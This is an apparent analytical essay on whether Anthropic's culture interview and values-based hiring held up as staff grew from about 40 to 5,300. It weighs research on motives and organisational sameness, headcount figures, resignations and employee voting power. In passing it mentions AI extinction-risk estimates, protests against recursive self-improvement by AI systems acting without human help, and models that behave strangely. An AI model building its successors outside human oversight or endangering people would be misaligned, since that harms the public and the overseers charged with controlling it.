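A 2014 study of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, provides good evidence that motives last. Amy Wrzesniewski, Barry Schwartz and colleagues used a survey in which new cadets rated their reasons for attending, and followed more than 11,000 of them for up to 14 years. Cadets with strong internal reasons, such as wanting to be an army officer, were more likely to become officers, win early promotion and stay in the army after their compulsory service. The advantage was smaller among those who also had strong instrumental reasons, such as hoping for a better job later.

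These results support the claims that motives last and affect what people do. They also give a company that pays in very valuable shares some reason to worry, because even a sincere recruit may be less committed if money is a big part of the attraction. But the cadets already had their places when they answered, so they gained nothing by sounding noble. They also didn't become rich a few years later, so the study can't show whether a motive survives a windfall like the one at Anthropic.

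Circumstances can also matter more than motives. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 seminary students to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63 percent stopped to help, compared with 10 percent of those told they were late. The students' reasons for being religious made little difference to whether they stopped.

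This study was small, and it doesn't show that motives never matter. But an engineer who sees an odd test result the evening before a launch is also in a hurry. If Anthropic wants people to report such results, it may gain more by leaving slack in the schedule and making reporting easy than by adding an hour of interview questions about conscience.

### Whether hiring for shared values breeds sameness

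The main objection to hiring for shared values is that, even if the interview works, the company may end up with staff who think alike and don't notice their common mistakes. *The People Make the Place* (1987), by the psychologist Benjamin Schneider, is the classic account of how this happens. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them (attraction), organisations choose applicants who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). Over time the staff become more alike, even if nobody intended it, and Schneider warned that such an organisation may adapt badly when its circumstances change.

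In 1998, Schneider and colleagues tested part of this with personality data from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled each other more than chance would explain. This supports the idea that organisations become more uniform, but not the idea that uniformity harms them.

Anthropic's staff would probably become more alike in their views even without the culture interview. The company's leaders publish long essays on AI, which attract people who already agree with them, and employees who lose faith in the strategy can leave for well-paid jobs elsewhere. The interview adds to this effect by selecting among the people who apply.

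The sociologist Lauren Rivera found that selecting for "fit" can easily become selecting for similarity. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), she interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and observed recruitment at one firm. More than half of the interviewees ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. Fit often meant having similar hobbies, experiences and self-presentation, and interviewers often cared more about feeling comfortable and excited than about finding the most skilled person.

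Anthropic's interviewers ask about conscience rather than hobbies such as skiing, which is an improvement. But the interviews aren't fully scripted, so interviewers still have plenty of room to prefer people who talk as they do. Structure seems to limit this slightly. Sackett and colleagues report that the average gap between Black and white candidates' scores is 0.32 standard deviations in unstructured interviews and 0.23 in structured ones.

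How much it matters that staff are alike depends on what they have in common. A safety team gains nothing from a range of opinions about whether to falsify test results, so Anthropic can safely hire only honest people. But the company benefits from disagreement about which dangers are most urgent, how fast to build and how far to trust the leadership. An interviewer who rejects a candidate for worrying about emotional dependence on chatbots instead of extinction reduces the variety the company needs.

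Other evidence supports hiring for shared values. From the mid-1990s, James Baron and Michael Hannan of Stanford followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked founders how they had originally planned to choose, keep and manage staff, and sorted most of the answers into five models. Founders with a "commitment" model hired for cultural fit, hoped that people would stay because they felt attached to the company, and relied on colleagues to keep each other in line. Those with a "star" model recruited the most talented people they could find and gave them challenging work and autonomy.

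None of the commitment companies failed during Baron and Hannan's study, and they were the quickest to go public, but star companies gained more market value after listing. Baron and Hannan also found that changing the model later disrupted companies and increased staff turnover. Anthropic combines the two models, since it wants exceptional people who are also attached to its purpose.

These results count against the idea that hiring for shared values is simply bad for a company. But the commitment companies were a minority of the sample. Founders chose their own models, so founders who build a committed workforce may also be good at running a business. The companies were also much smaller than Anthropic is now.

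Moreover, surviving and going public quickly are commercial results. A company can succeed commercially while its staff share a mistaken belief about how dangerous its product is, and success will make that belief harder to question. Baron and Hannan did not measure how often employees object to bad decisions or whether managers listen. To answer the worry about dissent, researchers would need to compare both at companies that hire for shared values and at companies that don't.

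## Whether the screening survived rapid growth

The young companies that Baron and Hannan followed were much smaller than Anthropic is now, but Anthropic was once as small. Vendrov remembers "about forty people" in its San Francisco office on his first day, in the autumn of 2022. By its stock market listing four years later, it had about 5,300 employees.

Saying that the screening survived that growth could mean that Anthropic still holds the culture interview, that interviewers are as strict as they used to be, or that new recruits are as committed as earlier ones. One of these can be true without the others. Anthropic could keep the interview but judge answers less strictly, or judge them just as strictly and still hire less committed people because candidates have learned how to prepare.

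### The pace of hiring

Published headcounts roughly show the growth. For each date, the last column shows the largest possible share of the staff at the listing who were already at the company.

| Date | Staff | Largest possible share of staff at the listing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | about 40 | 1% |
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 2% |
| End of 2023 | 300 | 6% |
| Late 2024 | about 950 | 18% |
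| May 2026 | a little over 3,000 | 57% |
| November 2026 | about 5,300 | 100% |

These counts use different methods, so small differences between them mean little. Vendrov's figure is based on a memory of how full an office was and may leave out people who worked elsewhere, which could explain why the total seems to double within three months. The jobs site TrueUp, using data from Workforce.ai, gives 4,000 employees for July 2026. A Puresource News article written after Anthropic had confidentially filed for its listing gives only about 2,500, which is probably an older number.

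The last two rows imply that about 43 percent of the staff at the listing had joined within roughly six months, since 2,300 of the 5,300 jobs did not exist in May. The share is higher if anyone left in that time, because Anthropic would have had to replace them to reach the same total. TrueUp also reports growth of 171 percent over the year to July 2026, which implies about 1,480 employees in July 2025. If so, at least 72 percent of the staff at the listing had been there for 16 months or less.

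The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated on the day of the listing that the median employee had been at Anthropic for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He based this on the company's age and growth, not on any figure from Anthropic. The headcounts are roughly consistent with his estimate. If nobody had left, the median employee would have joined when the company passed 2,650 people. Assuming steady growth between July 2025 and May 2026, that was in about March 2026, which makes the median tenure about eight months. Departures by longer-serving staff would shorten it.

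The company doubled in size about seven times in four years, or once every seven months. Hiring slowed after late 2024, and the next one and a half doublings took about 18 months. Since May 2026, staff numbers have grown at about the same percentage rate as in 2023. By Amodei's argument about talent density, a company is most likely to lose its common purpose when it grows this fast.

### How growth can weaken a screen

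The most obvious worry is that interviewers have too much to do. Growing from 3,000 to 5,300 people in six months means hiring about 88 a week. If three people take the culture interview for every one who joins, Anthropic needs about 265 culture interviews a week, or two to three each for 100 interviewers. At the same ratio, hiring 215 people in 2023 would have taken about 12 interviews a week, which is also two to three each for five interviewers.

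So each interviewer's workload could have stayed the same, provided Anthropic trained new interviewers as fast as it grew. Consistency is a bigger problem, because a hundred interviewers in different departments can't discuss puzzling candidates together and learn which of them is too lenient, as a group of five can. Since the questions are only partly scripted, their standards can drift apart without anyone noticing.

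Many interviewers may also be new. If Anthropic chose them at random from its staff, about half would have worked there for less than nine months. But it could choose longer-serving employees. Even if many of the 950 people on staff in late 2024 have left, the rest could easily supply 100 interviewers, though their teams would probably object to losing them for several hours a week. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how long its interviewers have typically worked there.

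Small losses also add up when each group of employees chooses the next. Interviewers tend to judge candidates against the colleagues they know, so their standard can slip a little each time the staff changes. Suppose that 95 percent of the original 40 employees were strongly committed, and that each time the staff doubled, the share among new recruits was five percentage points lower than among existing staff. After seven doublings, 77.5 percent of the staff would be strongly committed. With a gap of ten points, the share would be 60 percent. Nobody would see a sudden change in either case, because each intake would look almost like the one before.

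These numbers are invented, and the drift can go the other way if a company raises its standard as it becomes better known. But Anthropic's applicants have probably changed too, and a less committed pool would mean less committed recruits even if the interview remained just as accurate.

The jobs have also changed. Anthropic needs salespeople, lawyers and support staff, and Kedrosky notes that the company is moving towards building more of its own data-centre capacity, which requires people who know about power supplies and construction. Few of these people will have spent years thinking about AI risk. An interviewer can reasonably pass a construction manager who is honest and likes the idea of AI that benefits humanity. If Anthropic hires thousands of people like this, the share of staff who joined because of AI's dangers will fall even if the screening works as intended.

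Filling commercial jobs with people who worry about AI wouldn't necessarily help. Vendrov expected to help decide how Anthropic's models could do the most good. By November 2022 he had found that most of the decisions were already made, and that the company was pursuing "boring use cases" such as automated customer support to pay for larger models and more research. He lost motivation within weeks. A salesperson who enjoys selling would have been happier and probably better at the job.

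### The interview and its strictness

The procedure has clearly survived. Axios reported that all candidates still take the culture interview, and no account from 2026 describes a department that skips it. Anthropic also seems to have kept revising the interview as it grew. The question about the stock going to zero was new to two former employees, which suggests that the company adapted the interview to a new temptation instead of letting it become a formality.

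There is much less evidence on how strict the screening was. Anthropic has never released pass rates, and a rise in them could reflect coaching or better applicants as easily as more lenient interviewers.

The scorecards that Wilmers and colleagues analysed are the most useful indirect evidence. They show a growing emphasis on the mission for non-technical roles, which would be surprising if interviewers had stopped caring about it. But the scorecards cover only people who were hired, so they can't show whether a weak answer about the mission still leads to rejection.

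Anthropic could test whether its screening has become less strict, because it already uses Claude to transcribe interviews. It could take transcripts from different years, remove the dates and outcomes, and ask a few experienced interviewers to score them all. If answers that passed in 2026 would have failed in 2025, the standard has slipped. This would take a few days of work, and the company may have already done something like it.

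Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the screen does "a decent job". His opinion carries some weight because he knows the field well and doesn't depend on Anthropic for his salary. But he is judging from the people he meets, who are more likely to work on policy or safety than in sales. A decent screen can also produce disappointing results when most applicants are insincere, as the example with 1,000 applicants showed. Brundage could therefore be right about the interview even if the staff as a whole has become less committed.

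### Doubts about newer staff

Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to one source who spoke to Axios. In public he has sounded more confident, describing a company where everybody trusts the others to be there for the right reason. He may have been more candid in private. Or he may have been expressing a general worry, as any founder of a growing company might, and the source made it sound like a conclusion.

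If the report is accurate, it deserves attention, because Amodei knows more about his staff than any outsider and has nothing to gain by inventing a problem with people his own company selected. But he can know only a few of the thousands of recent recruits personally, and he may be judging the rest by the questions they ask at company meetings or by a few bad cases. People who joined in 2026 also had obvious financial reasons for joining, which makes them easy to suspect of greed, even if no one would have noticed equally mixed motives in someone who joined in 2022.

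*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which Fortune published nine days after the listing, gives the most detailed account of strain on the company's culture. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees had come from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. A company of more than 5,000 can't recruit mainly from those circles, because too few people in them have the skills it needs.

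Five sources are stronger evidence than one, but three of them had left the company, and people who leave are more likely than those who stay to think that a company has changed for the worse. The phrase "at times" is also mild, and could describe a company with a few bad quarters as well as one in steady decline. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision of building AI that puts safety and humans at the center. This predictable reply doesn't address whether the newer staff share that vision.

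Much of Nolan's article covers a different split, between Anthropic and its former allies outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters stood outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without human help.

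These critics object to what Anthropic does, and they might object just as strongly if every employee were deeply worried about AI, so their anger is poor evidence about the staff's motives. But it could affect who applies in future. On Mowshowitz's reading of the share-sale filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is the most dangerous thing an AI company could do will now hesitate to apply, however much they care about safety.

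Anthropic would then lose many of its most worried candidates before any interviewer met them. Those who still applied would include people who had thought hard about the plan and accepted it, and others who had never thought about it. Interviewers can use the culture interview to tell the two groups apart.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the AI industry. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the main stage of building a language model, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal's interview with him.

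Coxon mostly trusted his colleagues' motives but doubted that good motives would be enough. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, so his departure is not a clear sign that the culture had decayed. He worried about what would come next, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also thought that fear of OpenAI and of China was sometimes excessive and helped people justify pushing ahead. He told the Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

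Coxon's case even counts in favour of the screening. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he joined in about May 2026 and is the kind of recent recruit whose motives Amodei is said to doubt. He left about ten weeks before the stock market listing and two months before November, when the first of his shares would have become his to keep. Giving up those valuable shares is evidence of his motives that no interview can produce, although he could probably afford the loss better than most people because he still owned shares in OpenAI.

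This very public resignation shows that someone with strong safety motivation could still get a job at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when the company was already growing very fast. It is an unusual case, though, and one person can't show what thousands of others are like. State of AI suggests that a company that recruits people who take the risk of extinction seriously will occasionally see one of them act on that concern.

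The effect on the remaining staff is less encouraging. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research, had resigned in February with a letter that said "the world is in peril". In Schneider's account of how organisations become uniform, people who don't fit leave. If those who leave Anthropic are mostly the people most alarmed by AI, average concern among staff will fall even if interviewers never relax their standard. Two departures are far too few to show this pattern among 5,300 people, and alarmed researchers are more likely to explain their resignations in public than employees who leave because they are bored. Anthropic could use its exit interviews to find out whether the pattern exists.

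### Mixed motives in 2022

Vendrov's memories suggest that some early employees were not there for safety, although claims that the culture has declined often assume that everybody was. At lunch one day, when the company still fitted on two floors, somebody said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk", meaning risks to humanity's survival. Vendrov's teammate disagreed, saying that some of them were there because the technology was "really cool" and they wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

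The teammate had presumably passed a culture interview, since Anthropic has held them from the beginning. The interviewer either missed this motive or did not consider it a problem. Vendrov joined partly because serious people in Washington seemed to listen to one of the founders. So even when Anthropic was little known, had few applicants and offered shares that might have ended up worthless, it did not hire only people strongly motivated by safety.

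The awkward pause suggests that worry about AI was the normal reason to work there, and that people noticed when somebody gave a different one. If newcomers hear every day that the work is dangerous and that their colleagues came because of the danger, those who joined for the technology may start to take it more seriously. This works only while enough of the people around them are worried, and a sales team of 30 who all joined this year might find it awkward when someone mentions extinction.

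Founders could also enforce the tone in person. After the company surprised staff with a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on the office chat system that the dinner had made him uncomfortable. He said they were not there "to get rich and eat caviar" and that he would have preferred rice and beans. A founder can notice and respond to one dinner in a company of 40 people, but in a company more than a hundred times that size, somebody else has to do it, and it helps if that person has the same instincts.

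Vendrov warns that his memories show only what one junior employee experienced during a few months. One lunch is too little evidence to estimate what share of the staff had which motives, but it is enough to disprove the idea that everyone was there because of the risks. Anyone who wants to show that commitment has declined needs to compare today's staff with this mixed group, rather than assume that all 40 employees were fully committed.

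### Committed people who still join and stay

People with a long record of concern about AI have continued to join Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, for example, joined in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, a move he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team that studied how soon very powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. Nobody could have faked six years of such work to pass an interview. But he was an obvious choice for a job close to safety, and a company can attract such people to a few important posts while screening its other hires much less carefully.

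Some senior staff also speak about the danger in ways most companies would try to prevent. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). According to State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but that the risk from current models was low.

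Hubinger wrote this under his own name a few weeks before Anthropic was due to publish its share-sale filing, which suggests that an employee who is worried about AI can still say so at a bad time for the company. It is weak evidence about the people Anthropic has hired since May, because Hubinger leads a research team and worrying about AI is nearly part of his job. An equally frank post from someone in sales would be better evidence.

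*With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) offers some evidence of continuity. The journalist Alex Shultz complains that the listing has enriched many employees who are openly or secretly effective altruists, or at least curious about the movement. He has no wish to flatter Anthropic, so his claim is more credible than a similar one from the company would be. But he gives no count, and the richest employees are mostly the earliest, so the company could have a wealthy group of effective altruists from 2022 and thousands of recent recruits who are unfamiliar with the movement's literature.

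Amodei's efforts to maintain the culture are easier to document than their results. In a February 2026 interview, Puresource News reported, he said he probably spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on keeping the culture good. The higher figure he gave Jamie Dimon in November also includes recruitment, so his priorities may not have changed. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour, using a three- or four-page document on subjects such as product strategy and geopolitics. Staff jokingly call these talks "Dario Vision Quests", according to the Washington Post article excerpted by Slashdot.

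This is an unusual use of a chief executive's time, and it makes the culture less likely to be declining from neglect. But his time doesn't grow with the company. If he works 60 hours a week and spends 40 percent of them on culture, that is 36 minutes a week for each of 40 employees, or 16 seconds for each of 5,300. So he has to rely on talks and memos, which reach everyone but don't let him find out what each person thinks.

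Unlike screening, the talks influence people who already have the job. They might make up for a weaker interview, since a recruit who came for the shares could be persuaded after a year of hearing about the risks. They could just as easily teach that recruit which opinions to repeat. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, credits its hiring and later efforts with producing a safety culture that he considers relatively strong but still inadequate. He was judging the whole company in October 2026, so newer recruits could still be less committed than older ones.

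Comparing staff by the year they joined would be more informative than any of this. Anthropic knows which employees have pledged shares to charity, for example, and could check whether people hired in 2026 pledge as large a part of their grants as people hired in 2024 did at the same stage. It would have to allow for newer staff's less generous donation match and much smaller gains. A better test would be to survey staff anonymously on whether they would support delaying an important model by six months. If newer employees were much less willing than longer-serving colleagues in similar jobs, that would be solid evidence for Amodei's doubts.

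### What the share-sale filing gives employees

Staff motives also affect who controls the company, because employees other than the founders get shares with limited voting rights. In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic calls these shares Class E and restricts their votes to "certain limited matters". *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes these matters as specified protections.

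Employees can't use these votes to set strategy or choose the directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders can together elect every director. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The special share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

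Employees matter most if the founders and the Trust disagree, since on Mowshowitz's reading the founders need the employees' help to overrule the Trust. Suppose the Trust's directors wanted to hold back a profitable model and the founders wanted to release it. Employees who cared about the danger could refuse to help the founders, but those who cared mainly about the share price would have a strong reason to help. If instead the Trust were complacent and the founders were worried, committed employees could help the founders overrule it and act more cautiously.

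Newer employees could decide such a vote, if one is ever held. If Anthropic gives each employee the same voting weight, people hired since May 2026 would have held at least 43 percent of the employee vote at the time of the listing. If it gives more weight to long service or larger holdings, earlier recruits will have more influence, and any recent weakening of the screening will matter less.

The Trust's make-up makes staff motives more important. Mowshowitz thinks it looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The four trustees Lichtenberg lists are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be very good at noticing a conflict of interest or a reckless investment, but they would probably depend on people inside the company to tell them that a model was behaving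 strangely and explain why it mattered.

Employees also have informal power. Popular AI points out that the Trust doesn't manage the company from day to day, and that executives and staff decide how to train, release and price Claude. Staff can also threaten to leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most employees threatened to quit, though they had no formal vote, and Altman was back within days. Anthropic's staff could put similar pressure on the Trust's directors, and whether they would use it to speed up a release or stop one depends on why they work there.

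It also depends on what the culture interview has been selecting for. Employees who joined because they trust Amodei would probably side with him in a dispute with the Trust, regardless of which was more careful, while those who joined because they worry about AI would want to see the evidence first. Both groups could have passed the interview with sincere answers about the mission.

Anthropic can't easily respond to all this by hiring only the most committed people. Fortune reported that the company's prospectus names US immigration policy as a risk. Tighter rules would reduce the number of skilled people it could bring to San Francisco. If visas become harder to get while the company keeps growing this fast, managers with unfilled jobs will have more reason to ask interviewers to overlook an answer that raised doubts.
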